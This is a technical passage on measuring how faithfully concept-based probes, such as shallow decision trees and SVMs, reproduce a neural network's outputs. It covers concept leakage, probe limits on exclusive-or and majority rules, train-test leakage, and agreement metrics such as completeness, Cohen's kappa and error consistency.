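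The choice of pictures can limit fidelity even before concepts are used. In an experiment reported in a supplement to the conference version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), the researchers erased the scene network's last linear layer and retrained it to reproduce the network's original predictions. With all the activations available, the new layer agreed with the original on 63.7 per cent of Pascal pictures and 75.7 per cent of ADE20k pictures. The original layer was also linear and would have scored 100 per cent, so the shortfall came from the data used for retraining. The supplement treats these figures as upper bounds on what concepts can explain, but they are better read as reference points, because a probe with only a few inputs may overfit less than a full layer. Even so, a fidelity of 60 per cent on Pascal would seem much less damning compared with 63.7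 per cent than with 100.

Some concepts are also harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, adjusted for how common the positives are. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network had trained on them, while the concepts got only linear classifiers. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9 and 18.8. A poor "shower" detector may be responding largely to bathrooms, in which case it gives the probe a proxy for the model's output.

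What a concept activation carries also depends on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues found that a step along a concept direction in one layer usually has no fixed equivalent in the next, because ReLU makes the step's effect depend on the input. For example, if the step adds 2 to an activation of 3, ReLU's output rises by 2, from 3 to 5. If it adds 2 to an activation of −1, the output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1. In one of their networks, linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, yet the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. A fidelity probe doesn't use TCAV scores, but there is no reason to assume that a tree fitted to one layer would still work on another.

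Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement between concepts by training three networks on generated pictures of simple coloured, textured shapes. Colour and shape were independent in the first network's training data. In the second network's data, only triangles could be red, and in the third's, red and triangle always occurred together. The "red" and "triangle" directions showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as directions from repeated fits of the same concept. Directions for mutually exclusive colours often pointed away from each other, so a high "red" score also meant "not blue" and "not green".

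Even the small association in the second network gave "red" a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depended only on texture and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. A tree given the same scores could split on "red" and benefit from the information about triangles that the "red" scores contain.

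A concept direction can also encode location. When every example of "striped" had its stripes on the left, Nicolson and colleagues obtained a direction that depended mainly on the left side of the picture. They recommend plotting how strongly each region contributes to a direction, which would reveal the problem before anyone fits a probe to the scores.

### What rounding to yes or no repairs

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the simplest kind of leakage. At a threshold of 0.5, "wheel" scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both become "yes", so the tree can no longer use the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on synthetic data whose concepts were designed to be uninformative about the label. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

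The analyst has to set the threshold from the concept labels, before looking at the model's output. A decision tree also turns scores into yes/no answers, but it splits at the threshold that best predicts its target. In the wheel example, it splits at 0.95, which preserves the entire leak. The analyst therefore still has to round the scores before fitting a tree.

Researchers disagree about how much leakage survives rounding. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model that learns its concepts independently of the task and rounds them can't leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounded answers to a modest number of meaningless questions still captured more about the data than one might expect, and they conclude that leakage may always be an issue. Their view seems right for fidelity tests. Suppose a "wheel" detector works on cars but misses the wheels on most buses. Its rounded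 answers then separate cars from buses, even though the true answer is "yes" for both. Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, but the detector's mistakes can still correlate with the model's output.

Rounding concept scores to yes or no also removes differences in degree that are part of the concept. If a network distinguishes lorries from cars by the size of their wheels, a yes/no "wheel" score omits that size, so fidelity falls even though wheels are part of the right explanation. Rounding also makes the scores of inputs near the threshold unstable, since a slightly different concept direction can flip them.

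An analyst can fit the probe to both the graded and the yes/no scores and report the fidelity of each. A large gap shows that the graded probe depended on differences within "yes" or within "no", which may be leakage or real differences in how strongly a concept is present. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating such a gap as a sign that the concepts need to be replaced, or refined with experts' help. For example, splitting "wheel" into "small wheel" and "large wheel" would let the probe use size through named concepts that a reader can check.

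## How a shallow tree and an SVM learn to predict the model's output

The fidelity probe is an ordinary classifier trained to predict the explained model's outputs from the concept activations of each input. A shallow tree tests one concept at a time, while a linear SVM weighs all of them together. Some rules are easy for one to learn and impossible for the other, so a low score may be due to the choice of probe.

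### How CART chooses a split

The usual way to fit a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, describes the steps. The algorithm starts with all the training inputs in one group. It tries every threshold on every concept, chooses the split that leaves the two parts least mixed in the model's output, and repeats the search within each part.

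CART measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k),

where p_k is the share of the group to which the explained model gives class k. This is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different outputs. It is 0 when all the outputs are the same and at most 0.5 when there are two classes.

Suppose the model labels 60 of 100 inputs A and 40 B. The impurity is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The concept "wheel" is present in 50 inputs (45 A, 5 B) and absent from the other 50 (15 A, 35 B). The impurities of the two groups are 0.18 and 0.42, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.30. If no other concept or threshold gives a lower average, the tree splits on "wheel".

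Each leaf predicts its most common output, so this tree predicts A when there is a wheel and B when there isn't. It agrees with the model on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 inputs. Without the split, it would predict A for every input and agree on only 60. A second level can increase agreement further. If "headlight" divides the 50 inputs without a wheel into groups of 20 (14 A, 6 B) and 30 (1 A, 29 B), agreement rises to 45 + 14 + 29 = 88.

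CART chooses splits that reduce impurity, and a split can do this without increasing the tree's agreement with the model. Suppose the model outputs A for 80 inputs in a group and B for the other 20. A concept is present in 50 of these inputs, all of them A, and absent from the other 50, of which 30 are A and 20 are B. Splitting on the concept lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.24, but both leaves still predict A, so the tree still agrees with the model on 80 inputs. A concept can therefore appear in the tree without changing any prediction.

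The analyst has to stop the tree from growing too large, either by limiting its depth or by pruning it afterwards. Pruning, in its traditional form, looks for the subtree with the lowest value of

R + α × (number of leaves),

where R is the share of training inputs on which the tree disagrees with the model and α is a price per leaf. In the wheel example, R is 0.40 with no split, 0.20 with one and 0.12 with two. At α = 0.1 the totals are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.42, so only the "wheel" split survives. At α = 0.05 both splits do.

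CART never revises an earlier split in light of a later one. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so practical algorithms take the best split available at each step. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. If "wheel" and "headlight" are nearly tied at the root, a few new training inputs could swap them and change every test below. Fidelity might barely change, but the reader would get a different explanation. Refitting the tree on resampled data and counting how often each concept appears at the root would show whether this is happening.

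### The SVM's objective and its penalty

Write y = +1 when the explained model outputs A and y = −1 when it outputs B. A linear SVM computes w · a + b from an input's concept activations a and predicts A when the result is positive. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ζ_i

subject to y_i (w · a_i + b) ≥ 1 − ζ_i and ζ_i ≥ 0 for every training input i.

The margin is the strip around the boundary in which w · a + b lies between −1 and 1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. The slack ζ_i measures how far an input falls short of the correct edge of that strip. For example, suppose there is a single concept, with w = 2 and b = −1, and the model classifies three inputs as A. For an input with a concept score of 1.2, w · a + b is 1.4, so the slack is 0. A score of 0.7 gives 0.4, which is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the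 margin, so the slack is 0.6. A score of 0.3 gives −0.4, which is on the wrong side of the boundary, so the SVM mispredicts the model's output and the slack is 1.4.

The penalty C determines how much slack the SVM allows. A high C makes it fit as many training inputs as possible, while a low C lets it make more mistakes in return for a wider margin. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* calls 1 a reasonable default and recommends a lower value when the data are noisy.

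A poor choice of C can ruin the test if the concept scores are small. Suppose there is one concept, which scores 0.01 on 600 inputs that the model classifies as A and −0.01 on 400 that it classifies as B, so it separates the two outputs perfectly. To get every input out of the margin, the SVM would need a weight of 100, which carries a penalty of ½ × 100² = 5,000. At C = 1, the SVM instead minimizes its objective with w = 8 and b = 0.92, which makes w · a + b positive for every input. The probe then classifies every input as A, and its fidelity is 60 per cent. With C = 10, or with the scores rescaled to 1 and −1, its fidelity would be 100 per cent.

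Concept scores can be small, since the cosine between two unrelated directions in a layer with 10,000 activations is typically around 0.01. The scikit-learn documentation strongly recommends rescaling each input to an SVM, for example to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and applying the same scaling to the test data. A tree doesn't need rescaling, because the splits it can make depend only on the order of the scores.

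An SVM separates two classes, so predicting the output of a model with more classes takes several SVMs. scikit-learn's general SVM routine fits one for every pair of classes, so it needs three for the three intentions in the Minecraft study and 45 for a model with ten classes. With ten concepts, each linear SVM has ten weights, so a linear probe for ten classes would have 450, which is a lot to read.

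### Linear and radial kernels

An SVM's prediction can also be written as a comparison with training inputs. It is the sign of

Σ y_i α_i K(a_i, a) + b,

where K is the kernel, a measure of similarity, and α_i is the influence of training input i, which lies between 0 and C. Inputs well outside the margin on the correct side have no influence. The ones that do are the support vectors.

The linear kernel is the dot product a_i · a. The sum then collapses into one weight per concept, and the boundary is straight. The radial kernel is

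K(a_i, a) = exp(−γ‖a_i − a‖²),

which falls from 1 towards 0 as the two inputs move apart. At γ = 1, a training input at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has a similarity of 0.02. The prediction amounts to a weighted vote among the nearby support vectors, and the boundary can curve around them. At γ = 100 even a distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of practically zero, so only near-copies count.

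A radial SVM has no weight for each concept, so to follow one of its predictions, a person would have to look through perhaps hundreds of training inputs. High fidelity from a radial SVM is evidence that inputs with similar concept scores tend to get the same output, but it doesn't give the reader a rule.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose a network checks captions against pictures and raises a flag when exactly one of "cat in the picture" and "cat in the caption" is present, a rule called exclusive-or. Suppose also that the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, so the four combinations are equally common.

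No linear SVM can agree with this network on more than 75 per cent of inputs. Let f(s, t) be the SVM's value w · a + b when the two concepts have the values s and t, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. To be right every time, f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) would have to be positive and f(0, 0) and f(1, 1) negative. But for any weighted sum,

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1),

and a positive number can't equal a negative one. At least one of the four combinations must therefore be wrong. The rule "flag if either is present" gets the other three right.

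In practice, accuracy may be lower than 75%. On perfectly balanced data, the equation above means that losses on some inputs cancel any gain in y(w · a + b) on others, so no weights can reduce the total slack below its value at w = 0. Training the SVM then gives w = 0, and the probe predicts the same class for every input, which is correct half the time.

A tree of depth 2 can capture the rule exactly. It tests one concept at the root and the other in both branches, and each of its four leaves contains only one output. However, CART can't detect at the root that either concept is useful, because splitting on either one leaves the impurity at 0.50. For example, half of the pictures with a cat get a flag, and so do half of those without one.

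If the list contains only these two yes/no concepts, this does little harm. As long as the software splits anyway, the tree can split on either concept first and then on the other to predict the output. But if the list also contains eight irrelevant concepts, all ten are tied at the root, apart from chance differences, and a greedy tree starts with one of the two relevant concepts only about one time in five. If it starts with any of the others, a tree of depth 2 has an accuracy near 50 per cent.

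In *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain why changing the impurity measure doesn't help. When the inputs are independent and evenly split, every impurity measure ranks concepts by their individual correlation with the output, and in an exclusive-or those correlations are all zero. With n concepts, the tree may grow to a size on the order of 2ⁿ before it does better than guessing. They instead score a concept by how well small sets of concepts that include it correlate with the output. For a short list of yes/no concepts, a cruder solution is to have a computer try every tree that tests one concept at the root and one other in each branch. With ten concepts, there are only 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 such trees.

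Graded scores make greedy splitting worse, because even the right concept can get the wrong threshold. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves this for a version of exclusive-or in which the first threshold is effectively random. For example, suppose both scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true threshold for each is 0.5. If the root splits the first score at 0.8 and both branches then split the second at 0.5, the tree's fidelity is 70 per cent. If the analyst forces the root to split at 0.5, greedy splitting finds the correct remaining splits and fidelity is 100 per cent.

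It is unclear how often real networks follow such rules. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) notes that real data are unlikely to look like exclusive-or, so it also proves limits on greedy trees for monotone rules, in which adding a concept can never switch the output from yes to no. Both probes can handle many interactions between concepts. In the Minecraft game, critical victims die after five minutes, so a network might predict "critical victim" only if one is in view and the clock is under five minutes. A linear SVM can express this rule by giving each of the two concepts a weight of 1 and requiring a total above 1.5.

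### Majority

Suppose a model outputs "yes" when at least five of nine independent concepts are present, each present half the time. A linear SVM captures this rule exactly by giving every concept the same weight and placing the boundary between four and five concepts.

A tree of depth 3 tests only three concepts on the way to any leaf, so the other six are left to chance. Its best strategy is to predict whatever the majority of those three suggests. When all three are present, which happens one time in eight, at least two of the remaining six must also be present for the output to be "yes", and the chance of that is 57/64. When exactly two are present, which happens three times in eight, at least three of the six are needed, and the chance is 42/64. The cases with none or one present mirror these. The tree's fidelity is therefore at most

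2 × (1/8 × 57/64 + 3/8 × 42/64) = 183/256,

or about 71.5 per cent.

Accuracy rises slowly with depth. A tree can reach at most 78.5 per cent at depth 5 and 86.3 per cent at depth 7, and it needs depth 9 to be exact. Even if each branch stops as soon as the result is settled, the exact tree has 252 leaves. To be exact, the SVM needs nine equal weights and an offset.

So a researcher who saw only the shallow tree's 71.5 per cent might wrongly conclude that the nine concepts fail to account for over a quarter of the model's behaviour, though they account for all of it. This problem is less severe when concepts tend to appear together, as real ones usually do, because testing three of the nine is then a good guide to the rest. Still, a real model could behave much like the majority rule. Image classifiers commonly end in a linear layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations,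 and a shallow tree will do badly when that sum depends about equally on many concepts.

### Parity and the missing concept

Parity, the odd-or-even rule behind the coin-flip model, extends exclusive-or to any number of concepts. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) describe how losing one concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0. Their measure allows any mapping from the concept scores back to the model's layer, so a better probe wouldn't reverse the drop.

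Yeh and colleagues add that TCAV might not pick out these concepts, because it assumes that a small step towards a concept has a consistent effect on the output. In a parity model, adding a concept changes "even" to "odd" or "odd" to "even", depending on which other concepts are present.

Under the majority rule, losing a concept lowers the best possible fidelity far less. With eight of the nine concepts, it is 86.3 per cent, and a linear SVM can reach it. The tree of depth 3 still gets 71.5 per cent, since it never tested more than three concepts along any path. A shallow tree's fidelity can therefore stay the same when a concept is missing, and an analyst who tests the importance of concepts by removing them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the nine matters.

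With yes/no concepts, an analyst can directly check whether a probe does poorly because a concept is missing or because the probe is too weak. The analyst groups inputs with identical concept values and predicts the model's most common output in each group. No function of those values can agree with the model more often on the same inputs. For exclusive-or, this ceiling is 100 per cent, so a linear SVM that reaches only 75 per cent is too weak. When the model computes parity and one of the concepts is missing, the ceiling falls to about 50 per cent, which shows that the list of concepts is incomplete. The check needs plenty of data, because the prediction is always correct for a group with only one input, and many such groups would inflate the ceiling.

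A probe can also fail because it has seen too few examples. A radial SVM can express parity over any number of concepts, but learning parity takes a great many examples. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) proves that any kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2^d training examples to guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every possible parity rule over d concepts. For ε = 0.1, that is 922 examples with ten concepts and about 944,000 with twenty. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about the parity of all d concepts for kernel ridge regression, a related method, with any rotation-invariant kernel, including the radial one.

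These bounds are much lower when only a few concepts matter. For an exclusive-or of two unknown concepts out of twenty, the first bound falls to 190(1 − ε), since there are only 190 pairs. This no longer rules out a radial SVM succeeding with a few hundred examples, though it doesn't guarantee success.

### Comparing the two scores

A shallow tree and a linear SVM fail on different rules, so fitting both tells an analyst more than fitting only one. If the SVM does much better than the tree, the output probably depends on many concepts at once, as in the majority rule. The axes may also be blended, which hurts a shallow tree but not a linear SVM.

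If a tree does much better than a linear SVM, this suggests that concepts interact, as in exclusive-or, or that a concept matters only within a range. For example, if the model outputs A only when a "brightness" score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a tree can capture the rule with two splits on that score, but a linear SVM can't isolate the range using brightness alone. The analyst should first rule out bad scaling or a badly chosen regularization parameter C, since either can make an SVM perform poorly even on an easy problem.

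If the tree and the SVM both score low, the list may lack an important concept, the concept detectors may be inaccurate, or the rule may be too complex for either probe. A radial SVM or a deeper tree can help separate these explanations. If the stronger probe does well on held-out inputs, the concept activations did contain the information. But a stronger probe may also score high with meaningless concepts, so it needs a control for its capacity.

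Similar high scores are the most reassuring result, but they don't show that the probes have learned the same rule. The Minecraft probes scored 93.0 and 92.0 per cent. If they were tested on the same cases, their errors might overlap almost entirely or not at all, so they could agree on anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent of cases. Reporting the overlap would be easy, and the cases where only one probe is right would show where the choice of rule matters.

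A study needs to report the tree's depth and the SVM's kernel, because the terms "decision tree" and "SVM" don't specify either. By default, scikit-learn grows a tree to its full size without pruning, and *SVC*, its general SVM routine, uses a radial kernel. A study that relied on both defaults would have tested its concepts with a possibly very large tree and a curved boundary, although many readers would picture a short flowchart and a weighted sum.

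For the Minecraft tree, whose depth is unknown, the difference could be large. Oguntola and colleagues used ten concepts: four periods of the mission, three conditions for what players had been told, and three kinds of object in view. A tree of depth 3 contains at most seven tests, so it could use at most seven of these concepts. If their tree was that small, 93.0 per cent is an impressive result for a few concepts, but if it was fully grown, the figure could reflect hundreds of narrow rules.

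The analyst should also report the penalty C, the value of γ, any pruning, and how they chose these settings. They should choose them using a separate validation set, because trying twenty depths and keeping the one with the highest test score makes that score too optimistic.

### Keeping each trajectory on one side of the split

Near-copies of training frames can easily end up in the test data. The Minecraft data have about two frames per second, so if an analyst randomly assigns 80 per cent of all frames to training, about 96 per cent of the test frames will have a neighbour half a second away in the training data. The network will usually make the same prediction for both frames.

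This kind of leakage can badly distort a score. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three image networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from flat slices of 200 people's brain scans. Accuracy was between 66 and 69 per cent when each person's slices were kept together in either the training set or the test set, and between 94 and 99 per cent when they could appear in both. They then gave every person a random label, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks still scored about 96 per cent when a person's slices could appear in both sets, compared with 50 per cent when they were kept together. The inflation was larger in samples of 34 people than in the full set of 200, which is worrying for a study with 75 trajectories.

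*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) describes how a classifier trained on recordings of brain activity can learn to recognise a person from stable individual features and then give that person's label.

The Minecraft probes are probably less exposed than the brain-scan networks. A person's diagnosis is the same in every slice, whereas the Minecraft network's prediction changes as a player moves through the building, so the output can be inferred from the exact moment in a trajectory but not from the trajectory alone. What players had been told was also fixed for each trajectory, so concept scores that reflect those instructions could help identify the trajectory.

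The danger also depends on the probe. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, too few to store the details of 60 training trajectories. A fully grown tree can assign a separate leaf to a few seconds of one mission, and a radial SVM with a large γ can similarly classify near-copies by their closeness to individual training samples. Not reporting both the tree depth and the data split is therefore worse than leaving out either one.

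The remedy is to divide the data by trajectory before doing anything else. All missions played by one person should stay in the same split, as should frames from one video or crops of one photograph. Rescaling the scores and fitting the concept directions should use only the training trajectories, since either step can otherwise carry information about the test data into the probe.

Splitting by trajectory also gives a more realistic estimate of the result's uncertainty. Fifteen held-out missions might contain 18,000 frames, but those frames aren't independent, and two or three unusual players could shift the score noticeably. The analyst can estimate that uncertainty by resampling whole trajectories, as Ugail and colleagues did with people, and by rotating the held-out group until every trajectory has been tested once.

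## How agreement with the model is scored

The simplest score for a probe is fidelity, its rate of agreement with the explained model on held-out inputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy on the true labels, but the two are related because two classifiers that are both usually right must often agree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independently trained models that are right on 55, 75 and 95 per cent of inputs. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60 per cent of inputs, made up of the 55 it gets right and the 5 the best model gets wrong. The middle one must agree with the best on at least 70 per cent. Its higher agreement comes from its accuracy and doesn't make it a better copy, since neither model learned anything from the best one.

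Fidelity can also rise while accuracy falls. Stanton and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Their teacher was a ResNet-56 image classifier, and the student had the same architecture. When trained on little data, the student was more accurate than the teacher. Adding more images brought its predictions closer to the teacher's but made it less accurate. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

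### Completeness and the true labels

Completeness, as Yeh and colleagues define it, measures how much of the model's accuracy an analyst can recover from the concept scores. Write h for the model's layers after the chosen one, and g for any function that turns the concept scores a(x) back into activations for that layer. Then

completeness = (A_c − a_r) / (A_M − a_r),

where A_M is the model's accuracy, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_c is the highest accuracy that h(g(a(x))) can reach with any choice of g. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover all of the model's accuracy.

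Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so the formula never compares the surrogate's answers with the model's. If each is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, completeness is 1, whether they make the same 100 mistakes or different ones. If the mistakes don't overlap, the two disagree on 200 inputs, or 20 per cent. This is the most they can disagree, because two models with 90 per cent accuracy must both be right on at least 80 per cent of inputs. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives this bound in a comparison of language models with their compressed copies.

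In Yeh and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the completeness score is compatible with a wide range of agreement between the surrogate and the network. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, and four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. If guessing scores 0.5, the surrogate's accuracy was about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888. It could therefore have disagreed with the network on between about 1 and 21 per cent of reviews. The true figure is probably towards the low end, because the surrogate reuses the network's final layers, but this can't be confirmed from the completeness score.

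The completeness score can exceed 1. Suppose the model is 90 per cent accurate and the concept scores let a surrogate correct half of its mistakes. The surrogate's accuracy is then 95 per cent, and with a_r at 0.5 its completeness is 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125. This surrogate explains the model less well than one that repeats the model's mistakes.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, remove the problem by putting the model's output in place of the true label. They give the example of a model that decides on loans. To find out how an applicant's profession affects the decision, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repays. With this change the model's own accuracy is 1 by definition, and completeness becomes

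(fidelity − a_r) / (1 − a_r),

where fidelity is that of the best possible surrogate.

### A closed form for one yes/no concept

For a single yes/no concept and a model with two outputs, Feng and colleagues proved that nobody needs to train g at all. Code the model's output M(x) as +1 or −1, and the concept c as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The best possible agreement is

S = ½ + ½ Σ |E[M(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ),

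with the sum running over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. The term E[M(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the model's average output among inputs where the concept has the value ℓ.

Take the "wheel" example used to explain CART. Of 50 inputs with a wheel, the model labels 45 A and 5 B, and of 50 without one it labels 15 A and 35 B. With A as +1, the averages are 0.8 and −0.4, so

S = ½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80.

A surrogate that uses only one yes/no answer agrees with the model most often when it predicts the model's most common output for each answer. If outputs are coded as +1 and −1, and the average output among inputs with the same answer is e, the most common output has a share of (1 + |e|)/2. The tree with one split on "wheel" agreed with the model on 80 of the 100 inputs, the most possible using that split alone.

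The absolute values also explain why an informative concept can fail to raise agreement. In the other CART example, where the split lowered impurity without changing any prediction, the averages are 1 and 0.2, and S is 0.80. A probe that always predicted A would get the same score. A concept raises agreement above that level only when the two averages have opposite signs, because otherwise the best prediction is the same in both groups.

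### A new probe or the model's own final layers

A tree or SVM learns its own mapping from concept scores to outputs. Yeh and colleagues instead train only a function g, which rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept scores, and then run the model's own final layers on the result. Their reasons are that the score then takes the explained model's architecture and parameters into account, and that training g takes much less computation than training a replacement for those final layers.

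The first reason is weaker than it sounds. If the final layers can produce every class from some set of activations, a sufficiently flexible g can use any rule to pick a class from the concept scores, then supply activations that make the final layers output that class. Feng and colleagues' proof relies on this freedom. In a later chapter, Yeh and colleagues themselves describe the numerator as the accuracy of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores. So the model's own layers impose no restriction in theory, and the restriction in practice comes from the size of g.

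Yeh and colleagues used a g with 500 hidden units. With ten scores as input and 2,048 activations as output, it would have about 1.03 million parameters, while a tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests. Their surrogate also receives a score for each concept in every region of an image, which makes 490 scores for ten concepts in a layer with 49 regions. Kumar and Ahuja require a surrogate that a person can follow, and a g of this size does not meet that requirement.

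Zhang and colleagues avoid training a large g because their non-negative factorisation can already rebuild the activations from the scores. They don't fit this step to the model's output, so it can't learn a new decision rule. But it is designed to reproduce the whole layer, and it may lose a small variation that determines the output. A tree trained directly on the output, such as the one Mutahar and Miller train on the same kind of scores, could still use any trace of that variation in the scores.

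The two approaches can give very different scores for the majority rule over nine concepts. If a simple g can rebuild the activations from the nine concept scores, the model's own final layers will reproduce every output, while the best tree of depth 3 reaches only 71.5 per cent agreement. Reporting both numbers would show that the concepts contain everything needed to reproduce the outputs, but that a short tree poorly summarises how the model combines them.

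Running g's output through the model's own final layers doesn't show that the model uses the concepts, either. With the model that sorts animals by colour, g can learn from a "cat" score alone to produce white-animal activations for cats and black-animal activations for dogs. The final layers then give the model's original answer for 90 pictures in 100, as the tree did.

### Correcting for the most common output

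A probe that ignores every concept and always predicts the model's most common output can still have a high fidelity. If that output has a share m, the analyst can rescale fidelity F so that this constant guess scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

(F − m) / (1 − m).

The tree's 93.0 per cent agreement with the Minecraft network would score 0.90 on this scale if the most common of the network's three outputs made up a third of the total. It would score 0.77 if that output made up 70 per cent of the total, and only 0.30 if it made up 90 per cent. These shares are hypothetical because the real ones are unknown.

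Cohen's kappa is a better-known correction, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. It has the same form as the score above the majority guess, but replaces m with the agreement expected if the model's and probe's outputs were independent. If the model and probe output class k with shares p_k and q_k, the expected agreement is Σ p_k q_k. This can never exceed m, so kappa is always at least as high as the score above the majority guess.

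Suppose the model labels 900 inputs A and 100 inputs B. A tree matches the model on 885 of the As and 45 of the Bs, so its fidelity is 93 per cent. The table compares the tree with a probe that always predicts A. It also includes Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, which *ragR* (2026) reports alongside kappa.

| Score | Always predicts A | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 93% |
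| Above the majority guess | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

*ragR* notes that AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one class dominates. This can be useful for comparing two people's judgements, but it makes AC1 a bad choice here because a probe that has learned nothing scores 0.89. Kappa correctly gives that probe 0. For the tree, kappa gives a noticeably higher score than the majority correction because it compares the tree with a random guesser that sometimes predicts B, which does worse than a guesser that always predicts A.

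The score above the majority guess is more useful because it measures how much the concepts improve on having no concepts. It should appear next to the agreement within each class, which shows that the tree matches 98 per cent of the As but only 45 per cent of the Bs.

### Agreement on the model's mistakes

Correcting fidelity for class shares doesn't remove the effect of the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right in a task with two equally common classes. The probe gives the same answer as the model on 940 of those 950 inputs, but on only 5 of the 50 that the model gets wrong. Its fidelity is still 94.5 per cent, or about 0.89 on a scale where always guessing the majority class scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

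However, the probe has learned the task more than the model's behavior, since it repeats only one in ten of the model's mistakes. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the probe is right on 940 + 45 = 985 inputs, which makes it more accurate than the model it is meant to explain.

The probe can learn the correct rule even though it never trains on true labels. If 95 per cent of the model's outputs are correct and the rest follow no pattern that the concept scores can express, the mistakes act like random noise in the probe's training data. A shallow tree averages out this noise because it predicts the most common output in each leaf.

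Inputs that the model gets right can't distinguish a copy of the model from an independent solution to the same task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, points out that two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on 90.5 per cent of answers even if their errors are independent. It therefore uses error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to whether each observer was right or wrong on each item. In the example above, independent errors would give an agreement of 0.95 × 0.985 + 0.05 × 0.015 = 93.65 per cent. The observed 94.5 per cent is barely higher, and error consistency is only

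(0.945 − 0.9365) / (1 − 0.9365) ≈ 0.13.

Error consistency has its own weaknesses. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), it is undefined when both classifiers are always right and 0 when only one is. Its possible range also depends on the gap between their accuracies. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), an earlier comparison of image networks and people, warns that kappa corrects for accuracy without being independent of it. With three or more classes, the score also treats two different wrong answers as consistent, so a probe that wrongly predicts "bus" where the model wrongly predicts "lorry" gets credit for a mistake it hasn't reproduced.

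For a fidelity test, it is simpler to report how often the probe gives the model's exact answer on inputs the model gets wrong. An accurate model makes few mistakes, so the rate should be reported with a margin of error. With 5 matches out of 50, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 21 per cent. An analyst can narrow the interval by testing on more inputs or by adding inputs on which the model often fails, though overall fidelity on the harder set no longer represents fidelity on ordinary data.

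Stanton and colleagues suggest a control that doesn't require many mistakes. They train a second teacher independently, fit a second student to it in the same way, and measure how often this student agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's fidelity reflects skill at the task rather than anything particular to its teacher. The same control would work for trees fitted to two separately trained networks. A version that takes less computation fits one tree to the model's outputs and another to the true labels, using the same concept scores. Unless the tree fitted to the outputs agrees with the model clearly more often than the tree fitted to the labels, its fidelity is weak evidence about anything specific to this model.

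### Distances over the whole output

Fidelity measures only whether the surrogate and the model give the highest score to the same class. Most classifiers compute a raw score for every class, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. A surrogate can match the top class and still get the rest of this output badly wrong.

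Kumar and Ahuja measure errors over all C classes in two ways. For logits z from the model and ẑ from the surrogate, the mean absolute logit error is

(1/(N × C)) Σ |z_i(x) − ẑ_i(x)|,

where the sum covers every input and class. For probabilities p and p̂, the distance is half the summed difference:

(1/(2N)) Σ |p_i(x) − p̂_i(x)|.

Halving the sum keeps the distance between 0 and 1.
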